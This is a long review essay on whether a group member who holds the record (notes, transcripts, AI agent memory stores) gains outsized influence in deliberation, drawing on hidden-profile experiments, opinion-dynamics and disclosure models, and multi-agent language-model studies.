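# Memory, records and influence in group deliberation among people and AI agents

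## What it means to hold a group's record

Group deliberation is discussion among members who must settle on one answer. The members may be people, as on a hiring committee, or AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks and exchange messages. Most groups leave some record of what they said, such as a transcript, minutes, shared notes or an agent's memory store, and members often have unequal access to it. A record holder is a member who can read, write or select from the record when the others cannot, or more easily than they can. Psychologists and computer scientists have each studied parts of the question of whether a record holder influences the group's conclusion more than their accuracy or evidence justifies.

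Suppose a panel of five people is hiring a head of accounts. They meet three times over a month, first to go through the applications, then to compare interviews, then to choose. Only one of them, Ruth, takes notes. By the third meeting, the other four have a general impression of each candidate and remember a few details. When someone asks whether the second candidate ever explained the gap in her employment, the panel looks to Ruth for the answer.

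Ruth has four powers, and a group could give each of them to a different person. She can read the record, so she can check what a referee wrote while her colleagues have to guess. She also writes it, and if she left out the explanation of the employment gap because it seemed dull, the panel has probably lost it. She chooses which parts the others see, because she summarizes the eleven pages in one and sends them that page before the last meeting. If the chair asks her to draft the recommendation, she also makes the decision, or comes close to it. A secretary without a vote has the first two powers but not the last. A chair who sees only the one-page summary makes the decision without having read the record.

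Software can enforce these splits. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents share with different permissions, some read-only, and a log of which agent wrote what. These permissions control reading and writing, but they don't settle who decides that one agent's note should become something every agent relies on. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) treats that decision as a separate problem. A system can keep every note, test notes automatically, apply principles that people wrote in advance, or have a person approve each one. In the one running system the paper describes, a memory file with no such check held three false but plausible entries until a later audit. This is an anecdote with no comparison group, but it shows how an error can get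 into a record and stay there.

The power to decide often goes to a single agent. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one representative agent consults its peers and then gives the user the final answer. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, by Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), the agent with the final say also did the writing. Agents speaking for simulated people held a discussion, a separate "Policy Writer" agent redrafted the group's policy after each round, and its last draft counted as the group's answer. The same model played the Policy Writer throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference another drafter would have made.

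### How an AI agent remembers

These agents "remember" only in a loose sense. A language model's answer depends on its training and on the text it is given, which engineers call the context window. The agent has no access to the last meeting unless something puts a record of it into that window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives a limit of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for recent models and 200,000 for others. Three hour-long meetings come to perhaps 30,000 words, so the record of Ruth's panel would fit easily, but accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills.

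The simplest record is a transcript pasted into the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Every agent that receives it has the same complete text. A summary is shorter but leaves things out. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Claude, describes "compaction", in which the system replaces a long conversation with a summary and continues from it. By default this happens at 150,000 tokens. Each new summary also covers the earlier ones, so after a few rounds an agent may be working from a summary of a summary. The guide calls the method "lossy by design" and warns that it can drop details "whose importance only becomes apparent later". Those details may be the ones that matter in a deliberation, since a fact about one candidate can look trivial until another withdraws.

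A scratchpad holds an agent's working notes during a task. The research agent in He's guide has a tool for recording findings, which vanish when the session ends. The reasoning a model writes before it answers is similar, but whether it is kept depends on the product. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context window for its newer models and removes it for many older ones. Two agents in the same discussion could therefore differ in whether they can reread their reasoning from an hour earlier.

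Persistent memory survives the end of the session. Anthropic offers a memory tool with which Claude creates, reads, updates and deletes files that remain available in later conversations. In larger stores, the system usually searches for entries that seem relevant to the current question and puts only those into the context window, so the search also selects what the agent sees. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) define persistent state by ownership. An agent that writes its own durable notes and acts on them later has persistent state, but one that answers from a long history someone has supplied does not. They point out that an old summary can override fresh evidence simply because the search finds it more readily. The panel analogy also leaves out the developer, who runs the storage behind Claude's memory tool and so controls what it keeps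 and for how long. The real record holder may therefore be someone who never takes part in the discussion.

Agents in one system can differ on each of these points. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* describes agents that share a set of files but have their own conversation histories, models and tools. Claude Code, the company's coding product, normally starts a helper agent with a blank history, but it also offers a "forked" helper that inherits the whole conversation so far. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, developers can attach a memory store only when a session begins, so an agent that starts without one has none for the whole session.

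Researchers who build agent teams choose among similar layouts. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) sets out three: private stores that no other agent can open, one store for everybody, and a hybrid in which agents keep their own experiences private but pool the procedures they have learned. A common store could give all agents equal access, but *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, reports that sharing everything brings clutter, agents competing to write, and no control over which role sees what. Experimenters sometimes remove the record altogether. The agents in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) see only the latest round of discussion, with nothing to show which of the answers was their own. No agent in such a group can be a record holder, which makes the group a useful baseline.

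### Measuring influence

Influence here means how far a member's contribution moves the group's conclusion from where it would otherwise have been. The group deliberates only once, so researchers have to estimate what it would have concluded without that contribution.

One approach compares a member's first view with the group's final one. Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons (2005), in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, studied 25 groups of business executives on a leadership course. Each executive read up on four candidates for a company presidency and ranked them alone; the next day the group discussed them and produced a joint ranking. An executive scored 10 if the two rankings matched and 0 if the group's was the exact reverse. The average score was 7.5.

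Anthis and colleagues used the same idea for budgets. Each simulated person divided a budget among four priorities by percentage. The score was 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between that person's percentages and the group's. Suppose someone wants 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the score is 80.

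Distance gives a high score for agreement, whatever its cause. If Ruth happened to favour the same candidate as everybody else, she would score 10 without saying anything. Anthis and colleagues addressed this by randomising features of the agents, such as how long their messages were and when they spoke, across 5,947 deliberations. The luck of holding a popular view then evens out, so a difference in average score between agents with long messages and agents with short ones reflects message length.

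The other approach is to remove information and see how the answer changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of outside information at a time and draws four new answers without it. This tests whether the answer depended on that piece, not whether the answer was correct. Information that supports what the model would have answered anyway counts as having no influence. The method misses redundant evidence. If Ruth's notes and a colleague's memory both contain the decisive fact, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear to have no influence.

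Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, used a finer scale. They took an agent that had answered X and was about to read a message from a peer who had answered Y, and computed

m = log p(Y) − log p(X),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. The effect of the message is m after reading it minus m when the agent reads no peer message at all. The measure picks up a shift even when the agent sticks with X. The researchers also ran the message with only its answer, and with only its reasoning, to see which part did the work. In a further test they kept a text identical and changed its supposed author from another agent to the reader itself, and its influence changed substantially. A record that garbles who said what could therefore shift a decision without altering a single argument.

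Neither Abele and colleagues nor Batra and colleagues varied who held a record. Abele's executives all had access to the same database but differed in what they had time to read, and Batra's agents all received one another's latest answers. To isolate the effect of the notes on our panel, an experimenter would have to keep Ruth in the room and take her notebook away, or give the notebook to a randomly chosen colleague. Removing Ruth would also remove her judgement and manner, so the experimenter could not separate their effects from the notebook's.

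If Ruth's notes are right and her colleagues' memories are wrong, the panel should rely on her, even if that gives her a large influence. Influence is outsized only when it exceeds what the member's accuracy or evidence justifies, so a study needs a standard of accuracy as well as a measure of influence to detect it. Abele and colleagues used experts' ranking of the same four candidates as their standard, and scored each executive on how close their own ranking came to it. Executives closer to the expert ranking had more influence. So did executives with high cognitive centrality, meaning that the other members also knew much of what they knew, even after the analysis accounted for accuracy. The amount an executive had read did not explain this. The reading was not assigned at random, so some other trait of the central members could have contributed to their influence.

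Agents in AI groups face a similar difficulty. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of opinion change to argue that a group can outperform its individual agents when influence follows competence. Agents cannot observe competence directly, so the paper looks at visible stand-ins, such as how confident an agent seems and whether it starts out agreeing with the others. Holding the notes may well be another stand-in, and a sensible one if the notes are good.

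Good notes need to be more than accurate. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) finds that an AI group's decision depends on how the evidence left in its memory is balanced between the options. Ruth could record only true and relevant facts and still leave a page that favours the wrong candidate.

### The hidden-profile task

In a hidden profile, a standard type of group problem in psychology, the facts that every member holds favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling the facts that each of them holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the design.

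The researchers asked university students, in groups of four, to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 points. Candidate A had eight good, four bad and four neutral points, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. A was the best candidate only in the sense that the full set of information favoured A.

Some students read all the facts, and 67% of them preferred A before any discussion. After discussion, 83% of their 18 groups chose A. In the other groups, the researchers split the facts between members in one of two ways. In one version, each student's sheet listed all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, with a different two for each member. It also listed all four of B's good points and only one of its bad ones. If all four members had mentioned their two facts in A's favour, the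 group would have had all eight. In the other version, the researchers split the facts so that two members leaned towards B and two towards C, hoping that disagreement would draw out more information. Across both versions, 23% of students preferred A before discussion, and 18% of the 38 groups chose it afterwards.

So discussion improved on individual judgement when everyone had the facts but not when the facts were scattered, even though the instructions warned students that colleagues might know things they did not. Disagreement did not help either. Only seven of the 38 groups chose A, and all seven happened to start with at least two members who already liked A. The outcome depended mostly on how many members supported each candidate at the start. Across all conditions, 25 groups began with three members behind one candidate, and 24 of them chose that candidate.

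Later groups have done somewhat better. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran new hidden-profile tasks with people, who were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it. With all the facts from the outset, 60.4% were right. Talking helped, then, but recovered only about half of what the split had cost. (Groups of AI agents showed a similar shortfall.)

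The 1985 experiment did not test a record holder, because Stasser and Titus collected the candidate sheets before the discussion and every student argued from memory. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes list two reasons for failure that involve memory: members have too much to remember, and they recall best what supports the option they already prefer. A student who had kept all four sheets could have laid out A's eight good points and overturned the group's choice, and would have earned that influence.

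A student with minutes of the conversation would have been in a weaker position, because minutes can contain only what somebody said, and may leave some of that out. In a study by Abele and colleagues, executives wrote up each candidate's strengths and weaknesses at the end of their meeting. They included 29% of the facts that members had repeated and 14% of those that came up once. Members were more likely to repeat a fact if more of them had read it beforehand.

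## Formal models of how memory becomes influence

Four models from psychology, sociology and economics each suggest a different way notes could give their holder influence. None of the models was developed to describe notes, so applying each one to a record holder requires an extra assumption.

### Recall

A fact that everybody knows can come up if any one member thinks to mention it, while a private fact depends on a single person. Stasser and Titus described this advantage in words in 1985, and their collective information sampling model of 1987 puts a number on it. Suppose each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. If n members know it, the group misses it only when all n fail to raise it, so the probability that it comes up is

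1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.3 and four members, a shared fact comes up 76% of the time and a private one 30%. If one member has notes that raise her own p to 0.9, shared facts come up 97% of the time (1 − 0.7³ × 0.1). Her private facts come up 90% of the time, while her colleagues' stay at 30%.

Whether this helps the group depends on what the notes cover. In the hidden profile of 1985, each of four students knew all four of Candidate A's bad points and a different two of A's eight good ones. With p at 0.3 for everyone, a discussion would bring out 2.4 good points and 3.0 bad ones on average, and A would look poor despite being the best candidate. If one student had notes on her own sheet, the averages would be 3.6 good points and 3.9 bad ones. A would still look poor, and half the good points would come from her. If her notes covered all four sheets, the averages would be 7.4 good points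 and 3.9 bad ones, and A's strength would be obvious.

The formula fits at least one experiment fairly well. Abele and colleagues cite an experiment in which six-person groups mentioned 21% of private facts and 70% of shared ones. Setting p to 0.21 gives 76% for the shared facts. But p depends on willingness to speak as well as memory. Members tend to raise facts that support the option they already prefer, and they may hesitate to mention something nobody else can confirm. In another experiment that Abele and colleagues cite, groups brought up more private facts when they could consult the information during the discussion. A record might therefore raise p partly by giving its holder something to point to.

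Groups can also mention a fact without using it. Cruz (1994), in *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*, describes an experiment by Boster, Hale and Mongeau in which some groups had a more appealing version of a hidden-profile task. Sixty percent of these groups chose correctly, a higher share than among groups with the duller version, although both were equally likely to mention the private facts. Cruz suggests that the successful groups may have repeated those facts more often, but nobody had counted the repetitions.

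The advantage of shared facts should shrink as a meeting goes on. After one pass with p at 0.3, the four members have left out 24% of the shared facts and 70% of the private ones, so the facts still unmentioned are increasingly private. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, report experimental support for this shift and warn that groups lose the benefit if they vote early. Cruz, however, found no link between longer discussions and correct decisions. If the shift is real, Ruth's notes should matter most in a short meeting, before her colleagues have had time to remember things themselves.

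### Anchoring

The sampling model concerns which facts come up. It leaves out how far each member's opinion moves on hearing them, which is the subject of a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, members keep mixing what they hear with the view they started from. If everyone listens equally to all members, themselves included, member i's view in the next round is

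xᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)x̄(t).

Here sᵢ is the member's starting view, x̄(t) is the group's current average, and γᵢ is the member's anchoring, a number between 0 and 1. A member with anchoring of 1 always keeps the starting view, and one with anchoring of 0 adopts the group average every round.

Eventually the views stop changing. Averaging the equation over all the members and solving for x̄ then gives

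x̄ = (γ₁s₁ + … + γₙsₙ) / (γ₁ + … + γₙ),

so each member's share of the final average is their own anchoring divided by the total. Shrink the hiring panel to three, and let Ruth have anchoring of 0.5 and her two colleagues 0.2 each. Her share is 5/9 and theirs are 2/9 each. If she began by scoring a candidate at 80 out of 100 and they began at 50, the average settles at 67, where equal anchoring would have given 60. They also never quite agree: Ruth ends at 73 and the others at 63.

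Each member's share of the final average depends only on how strong their anchoring is relative to the other members'. If Ruth's colleagues had no anchoring, even an anchoring of 0.05 for Ruth would eventually bring everyone to her score of 80, but slowly. After five rounds the average would have risen only from 60 to 62, compared with 72 if her anchoring were 0.5.

The claim that a record increases its holder's anchoring is an assumption. It seems plausible, because Ruth can reread her reasons for liking a candidate after her colleagues have forgotten theirs. But her notes also contain her colleagues' arguments, and rereading those might weaken her attachment to her first view. A record could instead increase her influence through the listening weights. Suppose all three members have anchoring of 0.2, but each gives half of their attention to Ruth, because she has the notes, and a quarter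 to each of the others. Her share is then 47%, not far from 5/9, even though she is no more stubborn than anyone else. An observer could not tell from the group's final answer whether the record had increased Ruth's anchoring or the attention given to her.

Bause and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five AI agents that exchanged answers over five rounds. They used three language models and 700 multiple-choice questions covering academic subjects, social bias and common sense. Each agent's view was the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The researchers allowed unequal listening weights and added a parameter for how much an agent sticks to its most recent view, as distinct from its first one.

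The mean squared error was 0.002, or a typical error of roughly four percentage points in the probability of an answer. This is a close fit, but the equation has 25 adjustable numbers for a group of five, and the researchers estimated them separately for each question. The agents also nearly always reached consensus, which under the model should happen only when there is little or no anchoring. When every agent's anchoring is close to zero, the shares are ratios of tiny numbers and become hard to estimate. Bause and colleagues left 4% of the fitted cases out of their analysis of influence because the estimates were too unstable.

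Within a group, the most stubborn agents had the most influence. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers calculated influence from the fitted anchoring. Their finding about confidence is more informative. They measured confidence by how far an agent concentrated its probability on one option before any discussion. Agents that were more confident than the others in their group tended to gain influence, and a statistical model that included confidence, competence and initial agreement identified the most influential agent about 90% of the time. Competence, measured as the probability an agent initially gave to the correct answer, was less strongly related to influence. Telling an agent to act as, for example, a doctor or a careless student also changed its influence.

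The experiment suggests that if access to a record makes an agent more confident without making it more accurate, the group is likely to give that agent more influence than its accuracy warrants. It does not show that notes create anchoring, because the agents did not have unequal records.

### Selection

Ruth may also want a particular candidate to win, and she decides which parts of the record her colleagues see. Economists study this kind of choice with persuasion games, which *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes as games in which sellers influence buyers by giving them verifiable information. Verifiable information can be incomplete. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), a message may be as vague as the sender likes, as long as the truth is among the possibilities it allows. If a referee gave a candidate four out of five, Ruth could report "at least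 three", but she could not report a five.

Suppose Ruth's notes contain a referee's rating, from 1 to 5, of the option she favours. Her colleagues know the rating is there and consider each value equally likely. If they inferred nothing from her silence, they would assume the average, 3, and Ruth would gain by revealing a 4 or a 5. Once they realise this, they take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so she would do better to reveal a 3. Silence now means a 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, so she reveals a 2 as well. In the end, silence can only mean a 1, and she gains nothing by hiding the rating. Vagueness fails for the same reason, since sceptical colleagues treat "at least 3" as a 3.

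Economists call this unraveling. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981 and summarizes the result as "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation". The argument holds only if Ruth's colleagues know what she wants. If they think she has no favourite, they have no reason to read her silence as bad news.

They also need to know what the record should contain. Suppose they think there is only an even chance that Ruth ever wrote the rating down. Silence could now be innocent, and the reasoning stops early. Ruth hides a 1 or a 2, reveals anything higher, and her colleagues respond to silence by assuming a rating of about 2.6:

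(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 2.6.

When Ruth is silent, her colleagues estimate the candidate's rating at 2.6, so a candidate with a rating of 1 gains 1.6 points. The gain would fall to 0.7 if the colleagues were 90% sure that the rating was in her notes, and would be 2 if they took silence to mean nothing. Their estimate of 2.6 is correct on average, but a candidate whose rating Ruth did not write down loses 0.4 points because the colleagues allow for the chance that she is hiding a low rating.

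Readers of a meeting's minutes are usually even less certain, because nobody who was absent knows how many relevant remarks were made. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) considers a related case, in which the sender has an unknown number of verifiable signals and chooses which to pass on. A sender may also stay silent because disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure is possible only if disclosing, after the cost is subtracted, never leaves the sender worse off than if the audience assumed the worst. Such costs include the effort of reading eleven pages aloud to a tired panel and the harm of breaking a referee's confidence.

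People are less sceptical about withheld information than the theory requires. In a simple disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been shown unless they received repeated feedback. The experiment did not involve group deliberation or minutes, but the receivers were in much the same position as colleagues reading Ruth's one-page summary.

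Scepticism can be harmful when the informed member cannot prove her claims. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game for AI agents, one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others. In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, uninformed agents that voiced doubt about its warnings entered the deadly room 44% of the time, against 21% for those that did not. The doubt may not have caused all of this difference, because whatever made an agent doubtful may also have made it reckless. But unraveling depends on being able to check claims, and the agents could not check the warnings. A record lets its holder prove a claim only if the others can inspect the passage she cites.

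### Repetition

Even an honest and complete record can mislead readers who lose track of where its contents came from. Suppose a colleague hears Ruth's estimate of a candidate in a meeting and reads it again in her notes. If he treats these as two separate pieces of evidence and gives each the same weight as his own estimate, Ruth supplies two-thirds of his conclusion instead of half. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias" in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (2003). In their model, a person's influence depends on their place in the communication network as well as on their accuracy.

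Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, work through a case with four people trying to estimate a number. Each starts with an equally reliable private clue, so the best group estimate gives every clue a weight of 25%. In every round, each person averages their own estimate with those they hear:

| Person | Listens to | Is heard by | Weight in the final estimate |
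|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 7% |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 19% |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 36% |

If Person 1's clue is too high by 42, the group's final estimate is too high by 16, compared with 10.5 under equal weights. Persons 3 and 4 are each heard by two others, but Person 4 has almost twice the weight because one of Person 4's listeners is Person 1, whom everyone hears. If Person 1 were the author of a widely read summary, anyone the author listened to would gain influence too.

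Brandts and colleagues then ran this network with real participants, who exchanged estimates for 16 rounds and earned more for accurate ones. As participants gained experience, the weights came close to the model's predictions. When the researchers arranged the four people in a circle, so that each spoke and listened to two others, the weights became more equal, again as predicted.

The researchers gave every participant sheets for writing down the estimates they received, and a diagram of the network was always in view. The bias still appeared, because the sheets showed who had sent each estimate but not whose clues had gone into it, and working that out round by round is difficult. Nobody had better records than anyone else, so the experiment tests the effect of a person's position in the network, not the effect of holding the record.

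Researchers disagree about which position in a network gives a person influence. In an earlier experiment by Corazzini and colleagues, the most influential people were those who listened to many others, not those whom many others heard. Brandts and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same network and found support for persuasion bias instead. Ruth's power to write the summary gives her influence if being heard matters, but her power to read everyone's contributions could be enough if listening matters.

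The same error can mislead a group even when its members share everything they know. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes three judges choosing between two job candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and B has three strengths and six weaknesses. All three judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, while each judge alone knows two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses. If every judge reads out every fact they know and a clerk tallies each remark, A ends up with six marks for and nine against, and B with nine for and six against. The group would then choose B, the weaker candidate, unless the clerk crossed out the repeats. A contributor tag, which lists the members who stated a fact, would let the clerk enter each fact once and still record who confirmed it.

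### Where the predictions differ

The models disagree about what would happen if Ruth's colleagues received her record, or if the panel talked for longer.

| Model | What the record changes | If every member has the same record | If the discussion runs longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which facts come up | Almost every recorded fact comes up, whoever raises it | The holder's advantage shrinks |
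| Anchoring | How far the holder's view moves | Influence evens out, but views stay further apart | The holder's advantage grows towards a limit |
| Selection | What the others can find out | The holder can no longer hide anything | No prediction without further assumptions |
| Repetition | How often the others meet the same information | Influence passes to whoever the record repeats most | The advantage of a widely heard member grows towards a limit |

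The anchoring prediction is the least intuitive. In the three-person panel, raising everyone's anchoring from 0.2 to 0.5 would give Ruth no more than an equal share of influence, but she and her colleagues would finish 15 points apart instead of 6. A shared transcript could therefore make a group fairer while making it harder for its members to agree.

The models also differ on whether the holder's influence is outsized. In the recall model, Ruth moves the group by supplying facts, and her influence is justified unless her notes favour one side. In the anchoring and repetition models, her influence can increase even when she is no more accurate than anyone else. In the selection model, whether it is outsized depends on her colleagues, who can protect themselves by learning what the notes ought to contain.

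An experimenter could test this last difference without changing the notes. Giving Ruth's colleagues a list of the documents she holds, but not the documents themselves, should reduce her influence if she has been hiding things, but should do little if her advantage comes from stubbornness or from her estimate being heard twice.

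## Laboratory experiments with human groups

Psychologists have tested parts of these models on people, mostly in groups without notes. They varied what each member knew beforehand, whether the group could look facts up, who did most of the retelling, and what a coordinator told members about each other's opinions. None of the experiments described here gave notes to one randomly chosen member and measured how much this changed the group's decision, so conclusions about Ruth's case have to be inferred from experiments that each tested part of it.

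### Who knows what

Kameda, Ohtsubo and Takezawa (1997), in *Centrality in Sociocognitive Networks and Social Influence*, argued that group members gain influence by knowing what other members also know. This casts doubt on the obvious explanation of Ruth's influence, that her notes contain things her colleagues don't know. They treated a group as a network in which the link between two members is the amount of information that both held before the discussion. A member's cognitive centrality is the sum of their links.

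To calculate it, make a table B with a row for each member and a column for each fact, and enter 1 where the member knows the fact and 0 where they don't. Multiplying B by its transpose B′ (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives the number of facts that each pair of members has in common. The centrality of member i is then

Cᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (BB′)ᵢⱼ,

which adds up i's overlaps with everyone else. Suppose Ruth and two colleagues, Sam and Priya, know seven facts between them:

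| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Fact 4 | Fact 5 | Fact 6 | Fact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sam | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Priya | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ruth has one fact in common with Sam and one with Priya, so her centrality is 2. Sam and Priya have two facts in common with each other, and each has one in common with Ruth, so they each score 3. Ruth knows more than either of them but is the least central. Her score would still be 2 if she knew ten more facts that the others didn't.

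Notes on what Ruth's colleagues know would have a different effect. If her notes covered all seven facts, she would share three with each colleague and score 6, while they would each score 5. If all three people had the full notes, everyone would score 14 and nobody would be more central than the others. A record therefore makes its holder central only if it covers what the others know. Minutes of a meeting that everybody attended mostly do that, unlike a private file on a candidate.

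Kameda and colleagues found in two studies that central members, who have seen much the same evidence as the other members, had more influence on the group's consensus, whether they started in the majority or the minority. Their influence from the minority is important because the shared evidence probably leads central members to agree with many of the others before anyone speaks.

Abele and colleagues looked for the same effect in their 25 groups of four to six executives. Every executive spent an hour at a computer that held roughly 400 pieces of information about the four candidates, and the computer logged which screens they opened. The executives chose what to read instead of being assigned facts, and a fact was private if only one member of a group had looked at it. Coders then watched videos of the meetings and noted which facts each group mentioned, which it repeated, and which it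 wrote on its final list of strengths and weaknesses.

| | Read by every member | Read by several members | Read by one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of facts per group | 85 | 187 | 44 |
| Share mentioned in the discussion | 12.7% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Share mentioned more than once | 4.4% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Share on the written list | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

The members of a typical group had read 316 facts between them, but they mentioned only about 27 and wrote down about five. At these rates, a fact that only one person had read reached the list roughly once in every six groups. Six of the groups never mentioned such a fact. The executives were used to hiring people, had picked their own reading and had to rank all four candidates, all of which should have helped private facts come up. In an earlier experiment by Hollingshead, which Abele and colleagues cite, groups that ranked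 their options brought up more private facts than groups that only chose the best one.

The first step of this narrowing seems to reflect a common idea among the executives of what matters in a hiring decision, which guided both their reading and their conversation. The sampling model would instead explain it by the number of members who know a fact, since a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. Abele and colleagues checked how many of 576 other people on the same course had opened each item. The average was 85% for facts that a whole group had read and 30% for those that one member had read. Once the analysis included this popularity outside the group, the number of readers inside the group no longer helped to predict which facts came up.

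Groups repeated 36% of the mentioned facts that every member had read, compared with 26% of the other facts they mentioned. A fact's popularity outside the group made no difference to whether it was repeated. Repeated facts were about twice as likely to reach the list, and after allowing for repetition, neither the number of readers nor outside popularity had any further effect. If repetition caused this, a member who wants a fact in a jointly written summary could improve its chances by bringing it up twice. But the study can't rule out that groups both repeat and write down the facts they find important.

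Memory may be part of the reason. Abele and colleagues suggest that executives were more likely to remember a fact later if they had read it the day before and then heard it in the meeting than if they had only heard it once. Notes taken during the meeting might weaken this advantage, because people could read the fact instead of having to remember it. The executives wrote their list together at the end, so no single member held the group's record.

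Some of the findings about influence matter for Ruth. The average centrality score was 654, or between 130 and 220 facts in common with each colleague, depending on group size. Centrality and accuracy each predicted influence. Executives made an average of 98 remarks that the coders could classify, but the number of remarks did not predict influence (the correlation was −0.01).

Executives also had more influence when their colleagues were *less* central. Abele and colleagues compare such an executive to a manager whose specialists all report to her but seldom talk to one another. The comparison also fits a record holder who reads what everybody submits, but the study had no one in that position. Its central members happened to have opened the same screens as the others.

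A more serious problem is that the influence score rises with agreement, whatever its cause. Executives who had read the same material as their colleagues probably ranked the candidates similarly. The analysis allowed for accuracy but not for how many colleagues agreed with an executive at the start. The studies by Kameda and colleagues are better evidence on this point, since central members had more influence even when they were in the minority.

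Takenishi and Nakanishi (2025), in *Is accuracy in decision-making determined by cognitive centrality?*, asked 150 participants two-choice questions about the populations of Japanese prefectures and found no clear relationship between centrality and accuracy. If that holds more widely, groups that defer to members for being central give them more influence than their accuracy warrants. However, a population quiz differs greatly from a discussion of job candidates, and the executives' groups did reasonably well, averaging 8.4 on the ten-point scale of closeness to the experts' ranking, compared with 7.3 for individual members.

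Sargis and Larson (2002), in *Information Centrality and Member Participation During Group Decision Making*, assigned information to participants rather than letting them choose what to read. In each of 115 three-person groups, they picked a member at random and gave that person mostly shared facts or mostly private ones. Members given mostly private facts spoke less often and offered less information when they did speak. They also agreed less with their group's final decision, and their lower participation accounted for this. Holding mostly private facts reduced participation by more than holding mostly shared facts raised it.

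This is evidence against the simple view that holding private facts gives a member power. That member has more to contribute but may say less, and colleagues can't confirm what they hear. In a second experiment from the same laboratory, *Holding shared versus unshared information* (Larson, Sargis and colleagues, 2002), 34 three-person groups were asked to choose the best drug for a particular use after up to 25 minutes of discussion. Again, one randomly chosen member received either more private and fewer shared facts than the others, or the reverse. But this time the members with more private facts came across as more influential, because of how they behaved in the discussion.

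The two results don't directly contradict each other. Larson and colleagues measured perceived influence, and a member who keeps sharing new information may seem influential without changing the outcome. Sargis and Larson measured participation and agreement with the decision, and members can disagree with a decision they helped to shape. Both experiments suggest that the effect of private facts depends on how the member who holds them uses them. Ruth probably gains little in this way from a notebook that stays closed.

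Private facts can still greatly affect the quality of a decision. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Everyone received half of the evidence, and each member received a separate part of the rest, so that the right answer wasn't obvious to anyone beforehand. The groups spent more time discussing the shared facts, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected how well they decided. A member with good private notes may therefore deserve more influence than the group gives her, which is the opposite of the problem of a record holder having too much influence.

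### Facts that others can check

A group has some reason to be careful with facts that only one member knows, since that member's memory may be wrong and nobody else can correct it. Parks and Cowlin (1996), in *Acceptance of Uncommon Information into Group Discussion*, tested whether a written source solves this problem. Their four-person groups read and discussed facts about a familiar or an unfamiliar issue. Only some groups could obtain written summaries of the facts during the discussion.

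Groups that could check facts accepted a fact into the discussion when only one person put it forward, while groups that couldn't check needed two people. The difference was larger when the topic was familiar. Parks and Cowlin also estimated how much individual facts influenced the groups' choices. On the unfamiliar topic, groups that couldn't check facts were influenced more by a fact when more members put it forward. In groups that could check, a fact that only one member put forward was as influential as any other.

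The written summary corroborated a member's memory, as a second witness would. If Ruth reports that a referee had doubts about a candidate and Sam remembers the same thing, her colleagues will probably accept it. If nobody else remembers, she can show them the relevant page of her notes. This would give her an advantage over a colleague who remembers just as well but has no notes, which is reasonable as long as her notes are accurate.

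But the experiment varied access between groups, and everyone in a group had the same access, so it doesn't show whether colleagues would accept a fact because one member says it is in her notes. They might demand to see the page, and then her notes would help only if she showed them. They might also take her word for it and treat the fact as verified, though no one had checked it. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by giving one member the summaries and varying whether she may show them.

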